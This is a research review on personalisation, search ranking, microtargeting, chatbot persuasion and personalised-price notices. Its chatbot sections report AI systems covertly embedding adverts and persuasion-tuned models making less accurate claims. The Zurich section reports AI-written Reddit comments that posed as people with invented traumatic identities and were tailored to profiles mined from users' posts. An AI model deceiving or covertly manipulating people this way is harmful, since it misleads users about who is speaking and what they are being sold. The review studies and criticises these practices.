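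In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig accepts that ranking had an effect but argues that the headline measure exaggerates it. The measure adds up the gains from lists that favour opposing candidates, which could not occur together in an election because a search engine can favour only one candidate at a time. In India, where participants knew the three candidates and had a real vote to cast, each list gained its candidate the support of 2% to 4% of the people who saw it. Epstein and Robertson's often-quoted figure of 20% comes from the same Indian data after they removed people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, reasoning that a search engine would learn not to show them a biased list.

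They also reported shifts of up to 80% in some groups of voters, with the highest figure among moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. Zweig objects that researchers who examine enough subgroups will find a striking result by chance.

The effect in the online experiment is still large on a simpler measure. Support for Gillard rose by about 25 percentage points among people shown the list favouring her and by 6 points in the control group, so the biased order accounts for roughly 18 points. The same calculation for Abbott gives 19. Participants were choosing between unfamiliar foreign politicians in an election that was already over, so the Indian results are probably a better guide to the effect on voters who know the candidates.

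Epstein's group has since found similar effects on other subjects. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, used the 2015 British election and found an increase of 39.0%. The increase fell to 22.1% when a banner told participants that their results favoured one candidate, and to 13.8% when labels also marked which candidate each result favoured. Again, a participant could believe the banner and still assume that every other user saw the same biased page.

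For *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) recruited 1,137 Americans without strong opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. Biased lists of search results increased support for the favoured view by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. The 25.0% increase was a net gain of 31 people out of 246. The researchers didn't disguise the bias this time, and 38.2% of those who saw a biased list about artificial intelligence noticed it. They recruited the participants for the first two topics in March 2016, eight years before publication.

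It isn't clear that the order of search results itself persuades people. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions on debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist, ten search results with equal numbers on each side, and varied only the order. Most participants changed their attitudes after searching, but the order had no detectable effect on how much. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they examined.

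This could explain Epstein's findings, because the biased lists filled the first page with one side's material and participants spent most of their time there. They may have been persuaded by reading mostly one side, without giving extra weight to the top result. If so, their error is more like the social media user's, who mistakes a selected set of comments for the town's opinion, than the shopper's, who takes a high position as a sign of quality.

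People with firm opinions may react differently from others to biased search results. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) reports an experiment in which 257 people with an existing view on a debated topic saw search results with varying degrees of bias. About 19% abandoned the search, which the researchers think was probably a backlash against the results.

All these experiments assigned rankings at random, so they tested biased ranking rather than personalised ranking. Search engines could push voters in different directions only if the slant varied between users. *Web Search Personalization During the US 2020 Election* tested whether it does, using 150 simulated users in 25 American cities. Results differed between places with different political leanings, but not between users with different partisan browsing habits. A voter might therefore be wrong to assume that someone in another state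 sees the same slant, but would probably be right to assume that a neighbour does.

### Position in a feed

Ranking can also affect what people choose to read without changing their opinion of it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts. Each screenshot had ten posts, and participants had two minutes to pick one to three they wanted to read. Different participants saw the same ten posts in different positions, so the researchers could separate the effect of position from the appeal of the post.

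Moving a post from the top to the lower half of the feed cut the odds of someone picking it by about 40%. Participants picked the top post 628 times and each of the five posts in the lower half 411 times on average. Yet only 27 of the 585 participants said afterwards that position had influenced them, while 550 mentioned the content of the posts.

Participants also rated some of the posts for relevance, quality and whether they seemed misleading, and position had no detectable effect on these ratings. They probably read from the top and stopped when they had found enough, rather than treating a high position as a recommendation. If so, correcting a false belief about what others saw would have changed little. Showing or hiding the numbers of votes and comments also made no clear difference, although these numbers are direct evidence of other people's interest.

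The screenshots came from a feed of generally popular posts, so participants had good reason to assume that others saw the same feed, though Chan and colleagues did not ask whether they assumed this. On a feed tailored to the individual, a reader who mistakes the top post for the day's most popular one might have more reason to open it, but this experiment can't show how much more.

### Mistaking a tailored sample for the whole

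A reader who sees only selected material may draw conclusions about everything the selection left out. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (2025), tested this with a subject nobody could have a prior opinion about. Participants studied drawings of imaginary crystal-like aliens that differed in six features, such as brightness and curvature, and clicked on grey boxes to uncover the features. The aliens came in eight kinds, but participants were not told how many there were.

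One group saw all eight kinds of alien equally often and had to uncover every feature. A second group chose which kinds to study, without an algorithm. For three other groups, an algorithm modelled on YouTube's recommendation system chose the aliens. It estimated how many features a participant would uncover on each of 32 aliens and drew the next one from the 12 with the highest estimates, so it favoured aliens that were likely to keep the participant clicking.

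After 128 rounds, participants sorted new aliens into kinds and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. According to *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), the researchers recruited 343 people and analysed data from 200. Each of the five groups had 20 people for each of two sets of aliens.

People in the algorithm's groups looked at fewer features and saw a narrower range of aliens. At least 109 of the 120 never saw one or more of the eight kinds. The algorithm's groups made more errors in the sorting test than the group that had seen everything, and were often confident when wrong, especially about kinds they had rarely or never seen. SciTechDaily quotes Bahg as saying they were even more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

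The group that chose for itself was free to ignore some kinds, but it covered all eight fairly evenly and sorted them about as well as the group that had to look at everything. The narrowing therefore seems to come from the algorithm's choices, and not just from the freedom to skip things.

The results depend somewhat on the material and the scoring. Bahg and colleagues also tried a third set of aliens, in which several kinds looked so alike that even people who had seen everything confused them, and the algorithm made no clear difference there. On the two main sets, the evidence for an effect is strong on a measure that takes account of which kinds people confused, but weaker on the plain share of correct answers. A separate test, in which participants judged whether two aliens were of the same kind, showed no clear effect. The confidence finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

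The task with the aliens also leaves out much of the prior knowledge that people bring to a real feed. Someone who watches only action films from an unfamiliar country, the researchers' own example, knows that other kinds of film exist and can ask for them. But that person may still believe that most of the country's films are action films.

A further analysis by Bahg, Day and Galdo suggests that learners may become overconfident because they assume that unseen information resembles what they have seen. This is a belief about whether a sample is complete or typical, like the belief of Facebook users who thought they were seeing every post. It differs from the uniformity belief because a participant could have known that other people were studying different aliens and still overgeneralised, though knowing this would have given them a reason to doubt that their own selection was typical. The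 experiment had no group that knew how the algorithm was choosing, so it can't show whether this knowledge would have made people less confident.

Asking people how much an algorithm has influenced them is not enough to measure its influence, because they can misjudge it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which participants worked with either an accurate algorithm or a biased one. The biased algorithm increased participants' bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

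Zhong and Deng (2026), in *When Personalization Backfires*, came much closer to isolating the effect of what people believe about a selection. They showed 200 people identical reviews, presented either as a summary of all the reviews or as reviews filtered to match the reader's preferences. People who saw the "filtered" version were less confident in their decisions and more sceptical about the information's completeness and the system's aims. The researchers think this scepticism explains the lower confidence.

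Because the reviews were the same, the difference must come from what people believed about how a website had chosen them. Readers of the filtered version could infer that someone with different preferences would see different reviews. But they also learned from the label that the site was profiling them and leaving things out, so their beliefs about what other readers saw may not have mattered. The result concerns confidence, and people who feel less sure may still buy the same thing. It also doesn't show what people assume when reviews have no label, as is usual. If they assume the reviews are a fair summary, as the Facebook interviews might suggest, then unlabelled tailored reviews would leave them overconfident.

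Researchers could use the same method with comments on the bypass and ask participants to estimate the town's opinion. If those who knew the comments had been selected gave the same estimate as those who didn't, the false belief would matter much less than it does in the earlier example.

### Changing real feeds

The largest field experiments have not found that months of a tailored feed shift opinions a great deal, even if a few minutes with a biased list can shift them. Researchers from universities and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a series of these experiments on real accounts around the 2020 American election.

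*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 16,000 users who had agreed to take part. For three months, the researchers removed posts from half of these users' feeds if Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught the source publishing falsehoods. They report that this reduced exposure to such sources by about 70% but had no measurable effect on users' attitudes or beliefs. The ten outcomes on each platform included whether people believed false claims, how well they could spot them, how polarised they were and how much they trusted the media, according to an article by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, which the university republished.

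*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment by the same team with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political adverts for six weeks before the election. The published version (2026) reports no detectable effects on the outcomes measured, which included political knowledge, opinions of the candidates and turnout. This is evidence against a large effect of microtargeting, but most of the presidential adverts went to people who already supported the party paying for them, and many were requests for donations. Such adverts were unlikely to change many people's views, so the result is weaker evidence about adverts aimed at undecided voters.

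Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists several more papers from the project. Of these, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), whose title states its main finding, is the closest to the worry about one-sided feeds. Rizoiu notes that changing the feed's algorithm, removing reshared posts and even paying people to log off also barely affected attitudes in the short run.

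These results make it unlikely that such changes have large average effects on adults within a few months, but they are much weaker evidence about small subgroups. Suppose a trial puts 8,000 people in each of two groups, and half of them hold some false belief. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of just over two percentage points. If the change matters only to the most exposed 2.5% of users, there are 200 such people in each group, and the belief would have to fall by about 14 points among them for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

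That concern is realistic here because exposure to untrustworthy sources was uneven. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% saw from pages and groups. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no effect among heavy users either, though their estimates for this group are less precise.

For most participants the change was slight, removing about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Meta was also running emergency measures against falsehoods on everyone's feeds from early November, so the comparison group saw fewer falsehoods than usual. Rizoiu adds that the researchers could remove only the sources that fact-checkers had identified, and that 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, though the academics took no money from the company and had final control over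 the text.

The studies included only people who agreed to let researchers alter their feeds, and they may be more or less easily swayed than others. This can't explain why the two groups didn't differ, since both had volunteered, but it limits how far the findings apply to other people. The studies also did not include children, and a trial of a few months can't detect an influence that builds up over ten years. Epstein's group argues in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* that repeated exposure to similarly biased material causes larger and larger shifts, although that work also comes from controlled experiments.

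A more basic limitation is that the researchers changed some people's feeds but not their friends' feeds. If a platform changed everyone's feed at once, conversations between users would change too. The experiments also changed what people saw without changing what they thought others saw. The false belief that everyone had the same feed was probably about equally common in both groups, so even a perfectly precise estimate of zero effect would not show that the belief is harmless.

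The field and laboratory results are compatible. Participants in Epstein's online experiment knew almost nothing about Tony Abbott, read about little else for five minutes and gave their opinions straight afterwards. Facebook users in October 2020 had held opinions about Donald Trump for years and could also hear about him from television, friends and family. Tailored information therefore probably matters most for questions people have not thought about and cannot easily check elsewhere. These include many decisions about what to buy and many of the questions people ask chatbots.

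### Chatbots supplied with personal data

A chatbot can tailor its argument to one person at little cost, and no one else has to see it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personal data made such arguments more persuasive. Nine hundred Americans each had a short online debate with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Before and after the debate, participants said how much they agreed with the proposition.

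When GPT-4 had the personal data, it raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who had none. Without the data, its advantage over a human was about 21%, too small to distinguish from chance. Giving human opponents the data did not make them detectably more persuasive.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study, in which nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Using personal data to tailor the conversations added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to use plenty of facts and evidence, increased persuasion far more. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

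The two findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the researchers used different units, and an effect can look large as a change in odds but small as an average change on a scale. If half of a group would otherwise end up more in agreement, raising the odds by 81% increases that share to 64%. Hackenburg and colleagues measured average movement on a scale from 0 to 100, where a one-point rise could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in twenty moved by 20 points.

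The comparisons also differ. The 81% figure combines the advantage of the model over a human with the advantage of having the data. With the data, the odds were about 50% higher than for the same model without it (1.81 divided by 1.21), an estimate based on about 150 people in each group. An experiment of this size can easily overstate an effect, whereas one with tens of thousands of participants can measure a small effect quite precisely.

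Personal data may add little in a conversation, because a person who argues with a chatbot for ten minutes reveals what worries them and which points they find weak, and the model can respond to that without a profile. Salvi and colleagues' more formal debates, with set stages for opening statements and rebuttals, gave participants less opportunity to reveal these things. A company with years of someone's messages would have far richer data than age and party, but neither experiment tested data of that kind.

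*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters put candidates in order of preference. Participants used an AI-supported search that returned information either for or against ranked-choice voting, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. If this holds generally, two users who get different facts about the same question could end up further apart in their views than two who get the same facts in different tones.

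None of these chatbot experiments measured whether participants thought someone else would have received the same argument. As with targeted adverts, the people best placed to correct an argument shown to only one user may never see it. Users who assume that others see the same argument may therefore trust it more than they should, but this remains untested.

### Hidden promotion by chatbots

Companies that run shopping assistants have a reason to influence users, since sellers may pay for recommendations. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. They found that a conversational model could significantly shift people's preferences between products and, according to the title, could do so without people noticing.

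For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product adverts into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the adverts, and preferred answers with hidden adverts to answers without any. When the chatbot offered a clickable disclosure, they tended to ignore it and instead typed requests to change their advertising settings.

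Users' failure to notice promotion in a chatbot's reply is unsurprising, because a single sentence can contain both the advice and the promotion. Search engines show adverts in their own place on the page and usually label them, so users can learn to skip them.

Steering of this kind need not involve personalisation. If an assistant recommends a sponsor's running shoe to everyone who asks, users are right to think that others get the same advice, but wrong if they think it is independent. The belief that everyone gets the same recommendation matters when the assistant promotes an expensive shoe to some people and a cheap one to others. Someone who holds that belief may take the recommendation as the standard choice and see no reason to compare it with a friend's.

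### The Zurich test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert tailoring on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The comments came from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025, after hearing about it from the researchers.

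Some comments were generic arguments. For others, a second model inferred traits such as age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from the target's posting history, and the first model wrote an argument to suit those traits. A third set imitated the style of comments that had earned deltas before. In the researchers' unpublished draft, about 18% of the personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones and 9% of the imitations. Their figure for human commenters was about 3%.

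The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI-written comments. They also objected to the invented identities, which included a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People had discussed painful subjects with accounts they believed belonged to someone with relevant experience. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

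The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that they could not have run a realistic test if users had known. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since people who expect an AI-written argument may read it differently, but it doesn't explain why the accounts had to claim traumatic experiences. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

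The draft's figures give little evidence that covert personalisation is powerful, though critics often cite the test as an example of its power. Comments tailored to a profile of the target succeeded about one percentage point more often than generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the AI-written comments and the human ones was larger, but it could partly reflect which posts the researchers replied to, how much effort ordinary commenters make, and the AI-written comments' false claims of personal experience.

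The comments were also public, so a target who assumed that other readers could see the same personalised argument was correct. However, the target was mistaken about who had written it and did not know that a model had studied their posting history. In a private chatbot conversation, no other reader could have challenged the argument or noticed that the same account had claimed a different life story elsewhere.

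## What happens when people are told

Nobody told the Reddit users in the Zurich test that a model had studied their posting history, so they couldn't allow for it. In other experiments, researchers told people that an advert or a price was tailored to them and measured how they reacted. Most of these notices barely changed what people bought or how persuasive they found an advert. Sometimes people didn't notice them, but even notices they had to close before continuing made little difference.

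### Warnings on matched political adverts

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested warnings on political adverts that suited the reader's level of openness to experience, a personality trait that roughly means an appetite for new ideas. They drew the adverts from 1,552 that ran on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021, and used a language model to score how much each text would appeal to more or less open people. They recruited only people from the top and bottom 30% for openness, so that it was clear which adverts suited whom.

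Each participant saw 15 adverts without pictures or the advertiser's name. Ten matched the participant's personality and five did not. Five of the ten matched adverts, chosen at random, came with a pop-up that stayed on the screen until the participant closed it. In its final version, the pop-up described the advert as "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and probably a case of psychological microtargeting. Participants rated each advert from 1 to 5 by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "Overall, I like this ad".

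| Study | Participants | Unmatched adverts | Matched, with warning | Matched, without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

After the first study, the researchers tried to make the warning more effective. They shortened it and explained that a browser extension had compared the advert's text with the participant's earlier answers to a personality questionnaire. They also dropped adverts for government advice, such as Covid measures, because a warning on sound advice might confuse people. Study 2b repeated the revised experiment with people who had never taken part in the team's microtargeting experiments.

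Matched adverts scored about 0.15 to 0.2 points higher than unmatched ones. The warning had no detectable effect in the first two studies and a barely detectable one in the third. Carrella and colleagues conclude that warnings do not remove the advantage of matching and have too little effect to matter in practice.

The first conclusion is well supported. Each study had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% fall in the ratings of matched adverts, a fall that would have cancelled most of the advantage. The second conclusion is more doubtful, because the researchers treated any change below 0.126 points as practically zero, and a change of that size would have removed more than half of the advantage in all three studies. On average, the warning lowered ratings by about 0.04 points, a little under a quarter of what matching had added. A warning that reliably had this effect would be weak but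 still of some use.

Even when an advert carried no warning, the people seeing it knew about microtargeting. Every participant saw matched adverts with and without the warning, and the researchers had told them that the pop-up would appear on only some of the targeted ones. The studies therefore show how much marking individual adverts helps people who are already on their guard. An earlier pilot with 565 people came closer to comparing warned and unwarned readers, since only one of its two groups saw pop-ups. The warning again made no significant difference, but the pilot had only about a 25% chance of detecting the effect the researchers were looking for.

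All these results are ratings, not votes or donations. The researchers defend the measure by citing work on anti-vaping adverts, which found that the adverts people rated as more persuasive later left them less inclined to vape. They also suggest that a warning might stop people from clicking on or sharing an advert even if it doesn't change how persuasive they find it, but their studies did not test this.

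### How much a warning could remove

Matching had raised ratings by less than a fifth of a point on average, so even a reader who responded perfectly to the warning would have lowered her rating by no more than that. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) call the effects in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the earlier work on which these experiments build, "rather small". They estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, and that replacing the worst match with the best would persuade an extra 11,405. But "persuaded" here means that someone's rating of the advert crosses the middle of a five-point scale, and many people who like an advert a little more will still vote as they had planned.

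A common objection to matching adverts to readers' personalities is that adverts differ in appeal by far more than matching can make up for. Suppose readers give one of a party's adverts an average rating of 3.2 and another 2.5, and matching adds 0.18. People whose personality suits the weaker advert would rate it 2.68, so the party should still send them the stronger one. Matching helps only when the party has several adverts that are about equally good. The psychologist Tom Stafford, whose newsletter includes *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that exaggerated beliefs about microtargeting obscure its real risks.

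Other research also suggests that fine-grained tailoring adds little. Argyle et al. (2025) found that political messages customised by a language model were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News) describes research in which targeting gave single-issue campaigns a substantial advantage, but the "micro" part mattered less than many people assume. If an advert persuades mainly because it is well written or makes a false claim, a reader who learns that its style suits her has little reason to change her mind.

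A banner worked better in Epstein and colleagues' search experiment on the 2015 British election. Participants learned from it that their results favoured one candidate, so they knew which way to correct for the bias and could look for pages on the other side. The pop-up about style did not show readers whether the advert was misleading, or in which direction.

A warning about style also does not address what may be a more serious problem with private political messages. Carrella and colleagues point out that a party can make contradictory promises to different voters, because only the sender and the recipient see each message. A party might promise drivers lower fuel duty and promise cyclists higher duty to pay for bike lanes. A driver who assumes that everyone received her advert will expect journalists and rival parties to hold the party to it. She is mistaken, and a notice saying that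 the advert's style suits her would not correct her. The notice would have to lead her to the cyclists' version.

### Learning to recognise a matched advert

People can learn to spot adverts matched to their personality, at least when they are looking for them. In *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) showed ten adverts for beauty products to 284 British women aged 18 to 40. Five targeted extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five targeted introverts. The women had to say whether each advert targeted their personality type.

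Before classifying the adverts, about half of the women answered eight questions about how extraverted they were and learned how they ranked among people their age. They had to stay on the results page for a minute. The others did the same with a questionnaire about how they got on with technology. The women who had learned how extraverted they were classified 90% of the adverts correctly, compared with 64% in the other group and the 50% expected from guessing.

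A second experiment, with 544 participants, tested which part of the exercise had helped. Nobody received a score until after judging the adverts.

| Before judging the adverts, participants | About extraversion | About technology |
|---|---|---|
| Read a description only | 72% correct | 70% correct |
| Read a description and answered the questionnaire | 83% correct | 67% correct |

Reading about the trait the advertisers were targeting made almost no difference. Participants improved only when they also had to consider where they stood on it, and moderately extraverted participants seemed to need their score as well. Most notices give only the kind of description that didn't help. Someone who reads that an advert is "based on your personality" might not know which trait it targets or how she compares with other people.

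The task was easier than judging adverts in a real feed. The participants knew that the adverts targeted different personality types, and they saw both kinds, so they could compare "Love the spotlight" with a slogan about beauty not always being "on show". An advertiser that accurately targeted an extravert would show her only the first kind, so she would again have to judge it without knowing what anyone else saw.

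Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether participants who recognised a matched advert found it less persuasive. Carrella and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they would, since their pop-up identified matched adverts for readers, who still found them almost as persuasive. However, the two experiments used different traits and products, and people may respond more strongly to something they work out themselves. Carrella and colleagues propose testing the exercise and the pop-up together.

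### When a notice lowers or raises the response

People may object less to tailoring than to how a company got their data. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Kim, Barasz and John found adverts became less effective when people discovered that the advertiser had used data in ways they considered unacceptable, such as using information from outside the platform or inferring things the user had never volunteered. A shopper might accept an advert for walking socks that was based on her buying boots from the same shop, but object to the same advert if the shop had learned about her hikes from another company.

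Carrella and colleagues' warnings may have had so little effect partly because participants knew that the personality data came from surveys they had answered on the same platform. The researchers also mention an "acceptability gap" found in earlier research: people were happier to receive personalised content than to have companies collect the data it requires. A notice that mentions only the tailoring leaves out the data collection, which is the part people dislike. If a notice about data sources did reduce sales, the cause could be anger about the profiling rather than people no longer believing that everyone sees the same content.

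A notice can also make tailored content more attractive, as a "recommended" label can. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants took the warning as confirmation that the advert suited them. This would often be a sensible reaction when shopping. If a woodworker learns that a toolmaker chose a chisel advert for people with his interests, he has some reason to think the chisel will suit him. He also learns that the toolmaker has a profile of him, but he may care less about that.

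In Zhong and Deng's experiment, people trusted identical reviews less when the reviews were presented as "filtered" for the reader. This suggests that the effect of a notice also depends on what people expected beforehand. People expect reviews to be reasonably complete, so learning that they were selected gives people a reason to trust them less. Hardly anyone expects a political advert to be balanced, so a notice gives readers little to revise. If this is right, notices should matter most for things that people assume are the same for everyone, which may include prices.

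### A price notice that few people remembered

In *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing*, Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues (2021) summarise an experiment they ran for the OECD. They tested 210 adults in Dublin in October 2019 and another 210 in Santiago, Chile, in March 2020. Participants first did a task that revealed personal information about what they might be willing to pay. They then shopped on laptops at two simulated retailers that sold equivalent items, each open in its own tab. One retailer personalised some of its prices, setting them above or below the other's. Some of the purchases were real.

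A third of the participants repeatedly saw a notice saying that the retailer had used their personal data to calculate its prices. Another third saw the same notice with an added explanation that their prices might be higher or lower than other people's. The rest saw no notice. The longer version is unusual because it directly contradicts the belief that everyone sees the same prices.

Few participants remembered seeing either notice. Between 6% and 38% did in Dublin and between 4% and 15% did in Santiago, depending on the version and on how strictly the researchers counted. Most people remained unaware of the personalised pricing. When the retailer had raised its prices, participants paid on average 2% more than the equivalent item cost in the other tab. Neither notice reduced this overpayment or helped people take advantage of personalised discounts.

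A likely explanation for this result is that people were concentrating on the products and prices and ignored the notices. A lack of alternatives can't explain it, because a cheaper offer was one click away. Shoppers in a real online shop have at least as much to distract them, and they have learned to dismiss cookie banners and other messages without reading them.

We can learn much less from the experiment about how people would behave if they took the notice in. About 70 people in each city read each version, and at most 27 of the 70 in Dublin remembered it. Even if all 27 had avoided every raised price, the group's average overpayment would have fallen only from 2% to about 1.2%, which would be hard to detect with so few people. Comparing the people who remembered the notice with the rest wouldn't solve the problem, since people who read notices are probably more careful shoppers anyway.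 A better test would require everyone to answer a question about the notice before shopping.

Wording may matter once people do read a notice. In two studies, van Boom, van der Rest and colleagues (2020, *Consumers Beware*) explored how people would respond if the law forced sellers to disclose discriminatory pricing. Some framings of the disclosure affected people's intention to buy, though intentions don't always predict purchases.

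### Calling a price unfair and paying it

The participants in Dublin and Santiago ignored the notices, but they did not approve of personalised pricing. When the researchers described examples, participants overwhelmingly called the practice unfair, even when it gave the customer a discount. Two thirds in Dublin and just over half in Santiago thought it should not be allowed online.

Dutch surveys found similar views. In *Does everyone have a price?*, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) surveyed two representative samples of more than 1,200 people each. The vast majority thought it was unfair and unacceptable for online shops to charge people different prices, and that it should be banned. But some pricing strategies that companies have used for decades were almost as unpopular. In a 2021 chapter, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that most consumers think a shop should tell them when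 it charges different people different prices.

These older strategies are unpopular, but people evidently go on buying from companies whose pricing they dislike, so judgements of fairness may not predict behaviour. If a kettle is worth £5 more to a buyer than its price, refusing it would leave her £5 worse off and probably wouldn't change what the shop does. She can therefore be right to buy it even if she thinks the price is unfair. A notice could damage a shop's reputation a good deal without much affecting the next sale.

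### New York's price label

Since 10 November 2025, companies in New York State have had to label personalised prices "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". This should be a much better test of disclosure than a laboratory shop, since millions of people are spending their own money. So far, there is little evidence of the label's effects.

Two weeks after the label became compulsory, Nguyen (2025), a former chief technologist at the FTC, noted in *How to Test New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law* that people had reported seeing it at DoorDash, Uber and Uber Eats. Nguyen listed as open questions whether shoppers see and understand the label, where companies put it and whether different customers get different prices. A year later, no published study seems to have answered them. New York's attorney general has told Instacart that its notices may not be clear and conspicuous,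 and may be missing from some pages, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

Nguyen points out that someone who does read the label still can't tell whether her price is higher or lower than other people's. This matters because many personalised prices are discounts. In *The Price is Right*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, Spivack (2026) writes that personalised pricing most commonly takes the form of targeted discounts and loyalty programmes. The Forum drew up its advice in consultation with companies. The shopper in the earlier example, looking at a £110 suitcase, should check only if the chance of a lower price is above 20%, so if just one labelled price in ten is raised, she would do better to ignore the label.

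More information would make the label more useful. Nguyen suggests that companies could also be required to reveal the range and average of the prices they charged over the past six months. A shopper who saw that others had paid between £95 and £112 for the suitcase, and £101 on average, would have a good reason to look further. Spivack recommends that any personalised discount be relative to a real baseline price, since a shop could otherwise raise its list price and offer nearly everyone a "discount".

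The label may also cover practices that customers would regard differently. TechSpot reports that Uber displays it in New York, and that a spokesperson named geography as one of the few factors the company considers. A campaigner at Consumer Watchdog, which wanted a ban, said Uber and Lyft quoted him much higher fares than his wife for the same trip to a Chicago airport at the same time. The cause can't be determined from one couple's experience, and it might have been a random test. But riders can't tell a fare based on their location from one based on their spending history if both carry the same label.

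Researchers could learn more by comparing New York with New Jersey before and after the label appeared. Suppose 40% of people who saw a fare in each state booked the ride before the label, and afterwards 37% did so in New York and 39% in New Jersey. The label would account for about two of the three points that New York lost, unless something else had changed only there. The researchers would also have to compare prices, because a company might stop personalising its prices in New York to avoid displaying the label, which would protect even the customers who never read it.

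They may not have long to do this. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill that would abolish the label and ban personalised pricing altogether, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). New York City's council approved its own ban in November, according to Berthiaume's *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (2026).

### Four steps at which a notice can fail

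A notice changes a decision only if the person sees it, understands it, believes it matters to her and can do something useful about it. Losses at each step compound. Suppose 38% of shoppers see a price notice, the highest figure from Dublin, and half of those remaining drop out at each of the next three steps. Fewer than five shoppers in 100 would then act on it. Researchers who recorded only purchases would probably find no effect, and they could not tell which step to fix.

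The easiest step to improve is getting people to see the notice. Carrella and colleagues made people close the pop-up before continuing, whereas Facebook gives its explanation only to users who click "Why am I seeing this?" Pop-ups interrupt people, though, and those who meet one on every page will soon close them out of habit. A shop could show them only when the difference is large, such as when a price is more than 5% above the average.

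*Why New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is Not Enough* (2025) argues that many consumers lack the background knowledge or tools to understand what companies disclose, and that companies have reasons to disclose selectively. A shopper who reads New York's label learns that her data affected the price but has to infer that someone else may be paying less, so she could read every word and still believe that everyone sees the same price.

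Some people understand the notice but don't think it applies to them or to the decision they are making. The participants in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* knew that a statistical model would set a price from their behaviour. They asked for less privacy, and made worse choices about it, when the data seemed to have little to do with the product. They didn't see that what they knew about the model applied to this data too. Naming the data in the notice ("your price is higher because you usually buy without comparing") would make this mistake less likely, but few shops would volunteer that information.

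Even a person who understands all this may have no good response. Nguyen argues that knowing about manipulated prices is of limited value to people without practical ways to respond. The participants in *Strategic Responses* could change their survey answers to get a better price, and they did this more successfully when the survey was closely related to the product. A customer whose price depends on five years of grocery purchases can't change those purchases. With a button that showed the price without her data, she could see whether the personalised price was a discount or an increase.

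## How people behave when they know they are tracked

A customer who knows that a company is recording what she does can change her behaviour from then on, though not her past five years of grocery purchases. Even without a notice, many people have a general idea that feeds, shops and search engines track them, and some respond by "liking" songs they dislike, avoiding certain subjects or opening a private window.

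### Training a recommendation system

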